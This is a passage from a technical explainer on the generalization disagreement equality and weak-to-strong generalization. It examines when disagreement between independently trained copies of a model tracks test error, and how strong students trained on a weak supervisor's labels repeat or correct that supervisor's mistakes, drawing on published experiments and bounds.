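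They used these observations to build a simplified model in which an image contains either a few common features or many rare ones. GDE follows from this model without assuming calibration, which they consider a strong assumption, but only for certain distributions of features. The model also predicts how merging classes or changing the mix of data will disturb the equality, and they used it to construct natural datasets on which GDE fails. These datasets have correct labels, so correct labels alone don't guarantee the equality.

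### Copies that agree on wrong answers

With correct labels, the equality fails most clearly when the test pictures differ in style from the training pictures. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. They trained five pairs of copies of ResNet50, a larger network, on each style and tested them on all four. Both copies in a pair learned from the same images.

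In one version, the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two copies had different initial weights only in the final layer, but they also differed in the data order and the random changes to the images. This is close to how a strong student is fine-tuned. Each cell below gives the error followed by the disagreement for these pretrained copies.

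| Trained on | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on photos | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.052 / 0.069 | 0.323 / 0.252 | 0.051 / 0.059 | 0.387 / 0.364 |
| Cartoons | 0.256 / 0.253 | 0.030 / 0.038 | 0.136 / 0.133 | 0.267 / 0.240 |
| Photos | 0.332 / 0.265 | 0.672 / 0.210 | 0.025 / 0.032 | 0.718 / 0.250 |
| Sketches | 0.519 / 0.414 | 0.306 / 0.256 | 0.520 / 0.291 | 0.044 / 0.046 |

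The copies disagreed slightly more often than they erred on the style they were trained on, but less often in 11 of 12 cases on a new style. The difference was often small. For example, copies trained on cartoons had an error rate of 0.256 and a disagreement rate of 0.253 on art, and the two rates were just as close on photographs.

Jiang and colleagues single out three moves as exceptions: photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos. From photos to cartoons, the copies were wrong on 67% of the pictures but disagreed on only 21%. Error minus disagreement is 0.462, so the two copies must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46% of the cartoons. The upper limit is 57%, which would apply if one copy was right every time they differed. So when the copies agreed, they were wrong between 58% and 72% of the time.

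Copies trained on cartoons and tested on art disagreed on 25.3% of the pictures and had an error rate of 26%. Copies trained on photos and tested on sketches disagreed on 25.0% but had an error rate of 72%. An observer could not have detected the higher error from the disagreement rate.

CACE separates these cases, but computing it requires the correct answers. It was 0.11 for networks trained on cartoons and tested on art, 1.07 for photos to cartoons, and 0.85 for photos to sketches. The gap for sketches, 0.468, is slightly more than half of 0.85, so it would violate the halved bound if the values were exact. But they are estimates from ten networks, and the disagreement between photo-trained pairs on sketches had a standard deviation of 0.135.

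Jiang and colleagues had expected pretraining to make the equality hold less well, by predisposing the copies towards the same features. In most of the moves between domains, pretrained copies instead satisfied it better than copies that started from random weights. Photos to cartoons is also an exception here. Without pretraining, the error on cartoons was 0.729 and the disagreement 0.443. Pretraining lowered the error by about 6 percentage points but more than halved the disagreement, which widened the gap between them. Shared pretrained weights are a plausible reason, but they cannot be the only cause of shared errors, because copies trained on photos from random weights had an error of 0.782 on sketches and a disagreement of only 0.239.

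The photographs in these experiments had correct labels, so wrong labels did not cause the copies' errors on cartoons. The copies probably learned to rely on the same properties of photographs, which led them to make similar mistakes on cartoons.

### Calibration worsens while the gap levels off

Kirsch and Gal examined whether calibration stays constant enough to rely on. They trained 25 copies of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They set a cutoff on how much the copies disagreed about an image and raised it step by step. At each step, they calculated the error, the disagreement and three measures of calibration error, including CACE, for all test images below the cutoff.

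All three measures worsened as more disputed images were added, and they were worse overall on CINIC-10. The same happened on ImageNet and PACS. Yet the gap between error and disagreement became almost constant, so error rose nearly in a straight line with disagreement. A shortage of disputed images doesn't explain this, because each later step on CINIC-10 added about 10,000 images to an initial group of 50,000.

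CACE thus grew where the gap it is supposed to limit did not. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures don't explain the equality. Their result suggests that the equality is more reliable than its theory implies, since something keeps the gap steady while calibration worsens.

They also found that averaging the 25 networks' class probabilities gave better calibration than counting their final answers, which the usual form of GDE does.

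### Fine-tuned language models

Later papers still cite the equality. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) refers to it when introducing the disagreement rate, its measure of how much a tiny disturbance during training changes the resulting image classifier. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes disagreement between independently trained copies as an accurate estimate of test error when the test data resemble the training data. It also notes that this line of work does not establish when independently trained models will agree.

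Results for fine-tuned language models are less encouraging. The earlier BoolQ and COPA examples came from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 results for RoBERTa-large, which also cover RTE, MultiRC and WiC. The study was not designed to test GDE. In MultiRC, the model judges proposed answers to questions about a text, and in WiC it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The rates are percentages, averaged over five seeds.

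| Task | Error | Disagreement | Disagreement ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 26.8 | 32.4 | 1.21 |
| MultiRC | 21.0 | 23.8 | 1.14 |
| RTE | 30.4 | 28.2 | 0.93 |
| WiC | 31.6 | 20.9 | 0.66 |
| BoolQ | 15.0 | 5.2 | 0.35 |

A sixth task, CB, is missing because its published figures contradict each other. An average accuracy of 98.8% allows at most 2.4% disagreement, but the reported agreement implies 8.4%.

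On MultiRC and RTE, disagreement would be a usable estimate of the error. On BoolQ it would be about a third of the true value. Chance variation between seeds cannot explain this gap of almost ten percentage points, because the standard deviation of accuracy on BoolQ was only about half a point. The COPA result is less certain, because accuracy there had a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

Disagreement doesn't rank these tasks correctly by error either. WiC has the highest error of the five but the second-lowest disagreement. Jiang and colleagues obtained good rankings when they compared different training settings on the same dataset, where the relation between disagreement and error was less likely to change.

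These models learned from correct labels and, like copies of a strong student, started from the same pretrained weights. Five tasks and one model are too few to show how often the equality fails in such cases, but they do show that the close match on CIFAR-10 cannot be assumed to be normal for fine-tuned language models.

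## What does the equality predict when the labels come from a weak supervisor?

The image experiments and the language tasks above all used correct training labels, but the theorem behind GDE doesn't depend on where labels come from. It compares the copies' answers with a label attached to each test question, and it holds for any joint distribution of questions and labels. The label can therefore be either the correct answer or the answer a weak supervisor would give.

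### The theorem with weak labels in place of correct answers

Let W be the supervisor's answer to a test question. Replacing "k is correct" with "W = k" in the calibration condition gives calibration to the weak labels: for every confidence level *q*,

Σ_k P(W = k and h_k = *q*) / Σ_k P(h_k = *q*) = *q*.

For example, if 80% of the copies answer "yes" to each of a group of yes/no questions, the supervisor must answer "yes" to 80% of that group. The proof by Jiang and colleagues then goes through unchanged, and its conclusion becomes

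expected seed disagreement = expected student-supervisor disagreement.

True error no longer appears in the equation. This result follows from the theorem by substitution, not from an experiment. The same substitution applies to the bound, so CACE computed with the supervisor's answers instead of the correct ones limits the gap between seed disagreement and student-supervisor disagreement.

The usual reason to presume calibration is that the training and test labels come from the same process. With a weak supervisor, that reason supports calibration only to the weak labels. Even that is uncertain when the student has learned much of the task in pretraining, so that its predictions differ from its supervisor's.

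Calibration to the weak labels is easy to check because the supervisor can answer the test questions too. This removes the circularity that Kirsch and Gal object to, but it also leaves the theorem of little use as an estimator, since anyone with the supervisor's answers can count directly how often a copy differs from them.

Sorting the questions by how the supervisor and a copy did on them shows how student-supervisor disagreement relates to true error.

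| Supervisor's answer | Copy's answer | Counts towards true error | Counts towards student-supervisor disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | No |
| Right | Wrong (new mistake) | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right (correction) | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer (repeated mistake) | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Yes | Yes |

New mistakes and different wrong answers count towards both rates, so they cancel:

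true error − student-supervisor disagreement = repeated mistakes − corrections.

If the copies are calibrated to the weak labels, expected seed disagreement can replace student-supervisor disagreement in this equation. Seed disagreement then underestimates true error whenever the copies, on average, repeat more of the supervisor's mistakes than they correct. For yes/no questions, this happens when they correct fewer than half of those mistakes on average.

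### The limit of perfect imitation

Two students trained with different seeds can give different answers only where at least one of them disagrees with the supervisor, so expected seed disagreement is at most twice the expected student-supervisor disagreement. If training drives student-supervisor disagreement to zero, seed disagreement also goes to zero, while the students' true error approaches the supervisor's error.

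If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of yes/no questions, perfect copies of it have a CACE of 0 against the weak labels. Against the correct answers, their CACE is 0.6. On each question, the copies give one answer a confidence of 1 and the other a confidence of 0. Both confidences are wrong on 30% of questions, so each adds 0.3 to the CACE.

### A test of 1,000 questions

Students that outperform their supervisors have not reached this limit. Suppose the supervisor makes 300 mistakes on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. All copies repeat 150 of these mistakes and correct another 50. On each of the remaining 100, half the copies are right. For simplicity, every copy is right on the 700 questions the supervisor gets right. The last three columns give expected numbers of questions.

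| Group | Questions | A copy is wrong | Two copies disagree | A copy differs from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, all copies right | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor wrong, all copies repeat the mistake | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor wrong, all copies correct it | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Supervisor wrong, copies split evenly | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

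The student's true error is 20%, seed disagreement is 5%, and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 10% of examples. The student has removed a third of the supervisor's errors, but estimating its error from seed disagreement gives only a quarter of the true rate.

The gap of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the 150 questions, 15% of the test, on which every copy repeats the supervisor's mistake. The evenly split questions add 50 to both the error count and the disagreement count, and the unanimous corrections add nothing to either.

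If the copies had also corrected those 150 mistakes, true error would be 5%, seed disagreement would still be 5%, and student-supervisor disagreement would rise from 10% to 25%.

This ensemble is calibrated to neither the correct answers nor the weak labels. On the 900 questions where all copies agree, they are right on 750 and match the supervisor on 850. CACE is 0.30 against the correct answers and 0.10 against the weak labels. Error and seed disagreement differ by 15 points, while student-supervisor disagreement and seed disagreement differ by 5. Each gap is half the corresponding CACE, the most that the halved bound allows.

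A real student would also make some new mistakes on the 700 questions that the supervisor answers correctly. Each new mistake that all copies share would widen the gap by one question. A new mistake made by half the copies would add equally to error and disagreement.

### Random flips and systematic mistakes

Wrong labels can also make disagreement too high. Suppose we label yes/no questions with their correct answers, but randomly flip each label with probability 0.3. If an ensemble reproduces these frequencies on every question, 70% of its copies give the correct answer and 30% give the wrong one, so the true error is 30%. Two copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so seed disagreement overestimates the error by 12 percentage points.

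A copy also differs from a newly sampled noisy label 42% of the time, as calibration to these labels implies. The estimate is too high because a randomly chosen copy gives the correct answer on 70% of the examples whose training labels are wrong.

The copies could instead average out the label noise by learning only the more frequent label for each kind of question. That label is correct for every kind of question, so error and disagreement would both be zero.

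Further experiments by Nakkiran and Bansal showed that image networks trained to fit every label reproduce the noise, as they did with the mislabelled cats. They relabelled a share *p* of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class as another class, and varied *p* from 0 to 1. The network's rate of making this mistake on test images rose roughly in line with *p*. If it had always chosen the more frequent label, the rate would have jumped from 0 to 1 at *p* = 0.5.

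In another experiment they kept each class's label with probability 0.5 and changed it to one of two other classes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. On test images from each class, the network predicted the three classes in close to the same proportions. If many copies of the network split their predictions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on each image, their error would be 50% and their disagreement 62%.

These experiments show how often one network gives each answer across many images, but not whether another copy makes its mistakes on the same images. Nakkiran and Bansal prove under mild assumptions that nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each test example the label of the most similar training example, also reproduces label frequencies. However, it has no random step, so all copies trained on the same flipped labels are identical. If each test example has the same correct answer as its nearest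 training example, the copies have an expected error of 30% but never disagree. Random flips make disagreement overestimate the error only if changing the seed also changes which examples a copy gets wrong.

What counts as random also depends on the student. Nakkiran and Bansal define a distinguishable feature as a way to divide the inputs into groups that the same kind of model could learn from the same number of examples. They conjecture that the predictions of a classifier that fits its training labels exactly will match the label frequencies within each group. For instance, a residual network can tell cats from dogs, so it can keep label noise on cats from affecting its predictions for dogs, but a simple fully connected network cannot.

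In every row of the table below, the supervisor is wrong on 30% of yes/no questions, but the pattern of its mistakes varies. The copies can tell the groups of questions apart. The middle columns describe copies that reproduce the label frequencies on every question, and the last column is for copies that learn only the more frequent label and therefore never disagree.

| Where the supervisor errs | Error | Seed disagreement | Error minus disagreement | Error when copies learn the more frequent label |
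|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time in every group | 30% | 42% | −12 points | 0% |
| 60% of the time in half the questions, never elsewhere | 30% | 24% | +6 points | 50% |
| Always in one group with 30% of the questions | 30% | 0% | +30 points | 30% |

The average rate of label errors is the same in each row, so it can't determine whether disagreement overestimates or underestimates error. Copies that reproduce the label frequencies disagree more often than they err in groups where the supervisor is usually right, and less often in groups where it is usually wrong. If copies instead learn the more frequent label in each group, they never disagree, so disagreement misses their errors in the groups where the supervisor is usually wrong.

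A weak supervisor that is a trained model probably makes errors more like those in the lower rows than those in the top row, because it tends to treat similar questions alike. A strong student may also recognise patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that a weaker model would miss, which would make those mistakes easier to learn. How far the student learns them in fine-tuning has to be measured, because it doesn't normally train until it fits every weak label.

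Research on finding mislabelled training examples gives some indirect support for the contrast. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) describes DisagreeNet, a method that uses agreement among networks to identify mislabelled examples and estimate how many there are. The estimates were especially good for symmetric noise, in which wrong labels are spread at random over the classes. The result is about training labels rather than error on test questions, so it doesn't confirm the figures in the table.

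### How far the student's error can lie from the supervisor's

Student-supervisor disagreement is a poor estimate of true error, but it does limit how far true error can be from the supervisor's own error. A copy starts, in effect, with the supervisor's mistakes, removes some and adds others:

true error = supervisor error − corrections + new mistakes.

Corrections and new mistakes both count towards student-supervisor disagreement, so neither can exceed it. Therefore

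supervisor error − student-supervisor disagreement ≤ true error ≤ supervisor error + student-supervisor disagreement.

This holds for every copy and any number of possible answers, without assuming calibration. But it requires the supervisor's error rate on the same kind of questions, which someone has to estimate from a sample with known correct answers. The same estimate can be used for every student trained by that supervisor.

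In the 1,000-question example, the bounds put the student's true error between 20% and 40%. Its actual error is 20% because it corrects a mistake every time it differs from the supervisor. If it had instead changed 100 of the supervisor's right answers to wrong ones, it would disagree with the supervisor just as often, but its error would be 40%.

The lower bound can also prove that seed disagreement is too low. True error exceeds seed disagreement by at least

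supervisor error − student-supervisor disagreement − seed disagreement.

In the example this is 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 points, which is the whole gap. The test works best for students that stay close to a fairly inaccurate supervisor. If a student disagrees with its supervisor on 30% of questions and the supervisor is wrong on 30%, the bounds allow the student's true error to be anything from 0 to 60%.

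In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar bound for models that output probabilities. They measure distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The student's divergence from the truth differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between supervisor and student. They note that training is meant to reduce the distance between student and supervisor, but the student needs some distance to improve much on the supervisor.

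### When departing from the supervisor must help

None of these bounds determines whether the student's disagreements with the supervisor are corrections or new mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) identifies conditions under which disagreeing with the supervisor always lowers the error.

Their setting is regression, in which answers are numbers and the distance between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs. The strong model has a fixed internal representation from pretraining, and fine-tuning chooses a function on top of it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

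- The available functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. This is true when fine-tuning adjusts only a linear output layer.
- The correct function is in the set, a condition called realizability.
- Training finds the available function closest to the supervisor's.

The distance that remains between student and supervisor after training is the misfit. Under these assumptions,

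student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

The proof treats the supervisor, the student and the truth as three points. The student is the point in a convex set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. If the angle at the student's point were less than a right angle, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set and come closer to the supervisor. But the student is already the nearest point, so the angle must be at least a right angle. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to truth and from student to supervisor.

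A second theorem relaxes realizability and allows a finite number of weakly labelled examples. This adds error terms to the inequality, which shrink as the number of examples grows and as the strong model becomes able to approximate the truth more closely. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the strong model's gain over its supervisor was close to the misfit.

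When the available functions are all the linear functions of the representation, the angle is a right angle and the inequality becomes an equality. The supervisor's mistake then splits into a part that the student's representation cannot express, which becomes the misfit, and a part that the student learns as if it were true. If the representation could express the supervisor's whole function, the misfit would be zero and the student would not improve on the supervisor.

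The 1,000-question example follows the same pattern, since the supervisor's error of 30% minus the student-supervisor disagreement of 10% equals the student's true error of 20%. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee this for yes/no answers. With answers coded as 0 and 1, the average squared difference between two models is their disagreement rate. But averaging two such models can give outputs of one half, so the set of yes/no models is not convex and the proof doesn't apply.

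In the regression setting, seed disagreement would give no information about the student's error. A convex set contains at most one function closest to the supervisor, so all copies of the student that reach it give the same outputs, whatever their seeds. They can all be more accurate than the supervisor and still have substantial error. The misfit does give an upper bound on the student's error if the supervisor's error is known.

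Yao and colleagues extend the misfit result to a loss based on KL divergence, again for regression with a convex set that contains the truth. Their bounds for classification do not guarantee that a student will outperform its supervisor.

### How the supervisor's calibration limits the student's

Yao and colleagues also relate the calibration of a weakly supervised student to that of its supervisor. They use the marginal calibration error. For each possible answer, it takes the average absolute difference between the probability the model assigns and the frequency with which the answer is correct at that probability. It then adds these differences over all answers. The result lies between 0 and 2. They prove that

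| student calibration error − supervisor calibration error | ≤ 2 √(1 − e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. As *d* approaches zero, the student inherits the supervisor's calibration error. The bound loosens quickly as the two move apart, to about 0.20 at *d* = 0.01 and about 0.62 at *d* = 0.1. It can therefore say something precise only about a student that imitates its supervisor closely.

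To test their theory, they trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to choose the less harmful of two replies. They used 4,000 examples to fine-tune the supervisors, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. Training larger students for more epochs, or passes through the data, lowered both their accuracy and their calibration error towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model, supervised by the smallest, eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. Its error rose while its calibration by this measure improved.

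That improvement concerns a single student's probabilities, whereas GDE concerns how final answers split across copies. Suppose a supervisor assigns a probability of 0.7 to its preferred answer on every yes/no question and is right 70% of the time. A student trained on these probabilities, as in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues, might reproduce them exactly. Each copy's probabilities are then calibrated to the truth, but every copy gives the supervisor's preferred answer, so seed disagreement is zero while true error is 30%.

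In this case the student's probabilities predict the error correctly, since a confidence of 0.7 implies that 30% of its answers are wrong. If the supervisor instead assigned 0.95 to answers that were right only 70% of the time, a student that reproduced the supervisor's probabilities would have a predicted error of 5%. Using probabilities instead of final answers therefore means assuming that the supervisor is calibrated, rather than that disagreement between seeds reveals all errors. Checking either assumption requires correct answers.

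## Do strong students copy their supervisor's mistakes?

Seed disagreement can miss a copied mistake only if the student learned the mistake. A student can memorize a wrong label on a training question, but it has no label to remember on a fresh one. It repeats the supervisor's mistake there only if something it learned in training leads it to the same wrong answer. True error and seed disagreement are both measured on fresh questions, so a memorized label affects them only if it changes the student's answers to other questions.

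### Agreement where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong

Burns and colleagues took all their supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family of pretrained models. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Besides the language tasks and chess puzzles, they had models predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. On this third task, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they reach with correct labels, far less than on the language tasks. On chess, students trained by the smallest supervisors closed almost none of the gap.

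After ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, students agreed with their supervisors on a large share of the test questions, often noticeably larger than the share the supervisors got right. This was true of all three tasks and all model sizes. In terms of new and repeated mistakes,

agreement − supervisor accuracy = repeated mistakes − new mistakes.

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, it repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it adds on questions the supervisor got right. If agreement is also above the student's own accuracy, the student repeats more mistakes than it corrects, and its rate of disagreement with the supervisor is lower than its true error rate. Burns and colleagues mention agreement below the student's accuracy only for a handful of settings, all of which used a modified training method, the confidence loss. In most of their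 ordinary runs, repeated mistakes probably outnumbered corrections.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate, and the training objective rewards imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. They warn that the trend may not hold for human supervisors. Future models will probably have learned a lot about human judgement in pretraining, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small language model's.

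A side experiment on images measured the net effect of weak labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image-recognition network with a 43.4% error on ImageNet. Each student was a linear classifier trained on the fixed internal representation of a stronger network.

| Student's representation | Error with weak labels | Error with correct labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 39.3% | 36.3% | 3.0 points |
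| DINO ViT-B/8 | 35.8% | 25.1% | 10.7 points |

Both students outperformed the supervisor, but the wrong labels lowered the stronger one's performance more. Training on wrong labels can also cause new mistakes, so the difference doesn't reflect only copied ones.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its test accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the preference task, the fall began well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular examples over many passes, cannot explain it. The student was apparently learning which kinds of question the supervisor gets wrong, and in which direction.

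With unlimited data, a student that keeps fitting the weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly. How much error it copies therefore depends partly on when training stops. Burns and colleagues tried stopping when the student agreed best with the weak labels on held-out questions, a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy would have recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than this method did. On the preference task, stopping at the best point recovered about 5 points more than training to the end.

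This also affects any estimate based on copies, because two students trained with the same recipe may reproduce few of the supervisor's errors at one point in training and many more later, even though the supervisor and weak labels stay the same.

### How the confidence loss lowers imitation

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the weak labels, which is large when the student gives a low probability to the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it contradicts the supervisor:

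loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, student's own answer).

CE stands for cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current probability converted to a yes or no. The formula amounts to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's and the student's answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, which counts as a "yes". With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, whereas ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.4.

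The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so at first the student learns only from the weak labels. It reaches 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff between "yes" and "no" moves so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits these tasks because Burns and colleagues made the two answers equally common.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% under ordinary training to nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss lowered student-supervisor agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. It also reduced the fall in accuracy late in training. For large gaps between student and supervisor, choosing the stopping point with correct answers instead of weak labels gained 15 points under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence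 loss. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The added term strengthens whatever answer the student already prefers, right or wrong. It can remove mistakes that come from the supervisor, but not those from pretraining.

A student that imitates its supervisor less is not necessarily more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students matched the supervisor less well, but their final accuracy was no higher. Stronger dropout, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and updating only a small number of parameters did not help significantly either.

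### The same number of errors, different results

To separate the number of label errors from their pattern, Burns and colleagues made six sets of weak labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. One set was the answers of a real weak model. For the other five they started from the correct answers and flipped:

- randomly chosen labels;
- the labels of the longest questions;
- the labels of the shortest questions;
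- the labels on which a strong model, trained on correct answers, was least confident;
- the labels on which that strong model was most confidently right.

How well the students generalized varied enormously between the label sets, although each set contained the same number of errors. Students trained on a real weak model's errors often improved at first, then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when the flipped labels were on the longest questions, where length alone predicts the error. With random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training.

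The two sets based on the strong model's confidence test how much its existing knowledge protects it from wrong labels. When the model is unsure, it has little knowledge to counter a wrong label. Wrong labels on examples it would confidently get right contradict its own answers, but they also form a pattern that a capable model might detect.

A simpler experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the mechanism more clearly. It used a mid-sized model's internal representations of questions from SciQ, a science dataset. The student was a linear classifier on all the features in these representations, and each supervisor was a linear classifier on only the first *k*, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than its supervisors and agreed with them far more often than they were right. When random label flips replaced the supervisors' errors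 at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

They then combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as this supervisor was before the flips, because it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by reading it. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks, and its results varied widely between tasks. Students had almost exactly their supervisor's accuracy, even though the same pretrained models could do much better. So strong models can lose their tendency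 to correct a supervisor's mistakes if those mistakes become easy enough to predict.

### Which cats does a network get wrong?

When Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with random flips, the students' predictions had almost none of these errors. In Nakkiran and Bansal's cat experiment, however, the network mislabelled about 30% of test cats, roughly the same rate at which cats were mislabelled in the training data.

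The difference probably comes from how long the networks trained. Nakkiran and Bansal trained theirs until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. They suspect that such a network behaves somewhat like a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it can repeat a memorized error on new examples that resemble the mislabelled one. When they stopped training early, the network had not memorized the wrong labels and did not reproduce the 30% rate on test cats. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for only two passes on the language tasks, so memorized labels should have less effect on how their students answer new questions.

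The experiment does not show which cats are misclassified. Rates can match even when many individual labels differ, as in another of Nakkiran and Bansal's results. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet called 20.9% of the dogs terriers, but it was wrong about whether a dog was a terrier in about 9% of cases.

The 30% error rate on cats is therefore compatible with copies that never disagree about cats, and with copies that disagree on 42% of them, the rate calculated earlier for random flips.

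Nakkiran and Bansal have some evidence that different networks err on different photographs. They conjecture that if 20% of the dogs in the training data are labeled "cat" and a network is retrained many times on fresh samples, it will call a single test dog a cat about 20% of the time. Preliminary experiments supported this, and in some of them new random starting weights had a similar effect to new training data. A vote can correct a mistake only if most of the voters don't share it, and they observed that a vote among several such classifiers came much closer to the best possible answers than the individual classifiers did, especially with noisy labels.

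These networks started from random weights and memorized errors that could not be predicted from the photographs. A trained supervisor's errors do follow patterns in the photographs. If it always mistakes cats in snow for objects, every student is trained on the same connection between snow and the wrong label, and the students are likely to mislabel the same test cats.

### When theory predicts correction

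In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study this kind of error by treating the supervisor's answer as a fixed function of the question and asking when a student must correct it. They argue that a student that gives similar answers to similar questions may correct a mistake, because copying it would also mean getting wrong many questions that the supervisor got right.

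A crude supervisor might label a negative film review positive because it contains the word "incredible". Many paraphrases of the review leave out this word or use "horrible" instead, and the supervisor would label some of them correctly. A student that gives the review and all its paraphrases the same label can copy the supervisor's mistake only by also mislabeling the paraphrases that the supervisor got right.

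The theorem relies on robustness and expansion. A student is robust on a question if it gives the same answer to all the question's neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Expansion describes how the supervisor's right and wrong labels mix among neighbours. If a student answers a share *p* of the correctly labelled questions both correctly and robustly, then with expansion *c*, the neighbours of those questions include more than a share *cp* of the wrongly labelled questions. The student answers these neighbours correctly too.

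Within a group of questions that share one correct answer, let α now be the supervisor's error rate and ρ the share of questions on which the student is not robust. Lang and colleagues prove that

student error ≤ student-supervisor disagreement + α(1 − 1.5*c*) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).

The theorem requires α to be below one half and limits how often the student may depart from the weak labels or fail to be robust. With no expansion and a perfectly robust student, its bound reduces to the one that holds for any student, which is the supervisor's error plus the rate at which the student and supervisor disagree. The bound falls as *c* grows and can drop below the supervisor's error. A second version requires only that, for most questions, the student gives the same answer as it gives to most of the neighbouring questions.

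Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if they tie. The student is a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation. The figures below are for reviews that the supervisor labels. The disagreement and student error are each the worst of five training runs.

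| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor error | 11% | 33% |
| Student-supervisor disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on student error (sharper version) | 5% | 37% |
| Student error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews, but was slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. On yes/no questions, the mistakes a student repeats and the ones it corrects add up to the supervisor's error. If the worst figures came from the same run, one can therefore calculate how many mistakes the student repeated from that total and the gap between its true error and its disagreement with the supervisor. By this estimate, it repeated about 1.5 of the supervisor's 11 points of error on negative reviews, or one mistake in seven, and about 19.5 of 33 on positive reviews, or six in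 ten. A student trained once on one set of labels can therefore correct mistakes in one part of a task and copy them in another.

Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on the student's representation as well as the labels. A classifier whose only input is which words occur in a review could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then fit the weak labels perfectly and repeat all their mistakes on reviews that contain those words.

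The argument does not depend on the seed, so every copy that meets its conditions must correct the supervisor. But where the supervisor mislabels a question and all its neighbours, no correct label nearby contradicts the mistake, so copies are most likely to learn the same error there.

### The part of an error that a student inherits

For answers that are numbers, the misfit result of Charikar and colleagues already splits the supervisor's error into a part that a linear student learns and a part that it drops. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, also allow for students that would make errors even with correct labels. Let *I* be the average squared size of the part the student learns, *F* that of the part it drops, and *A* the error it would have with correct labels. Then

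supervisor error = *I* + *F*

student error = *A* + *I*.

The student inherits *I* in full and beats its supervisor only if *F* is larger than *A*. The supervisor's accuracy alone gives only the sum of *I* and *F*. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether it can express the larger component of the supervisors' error.

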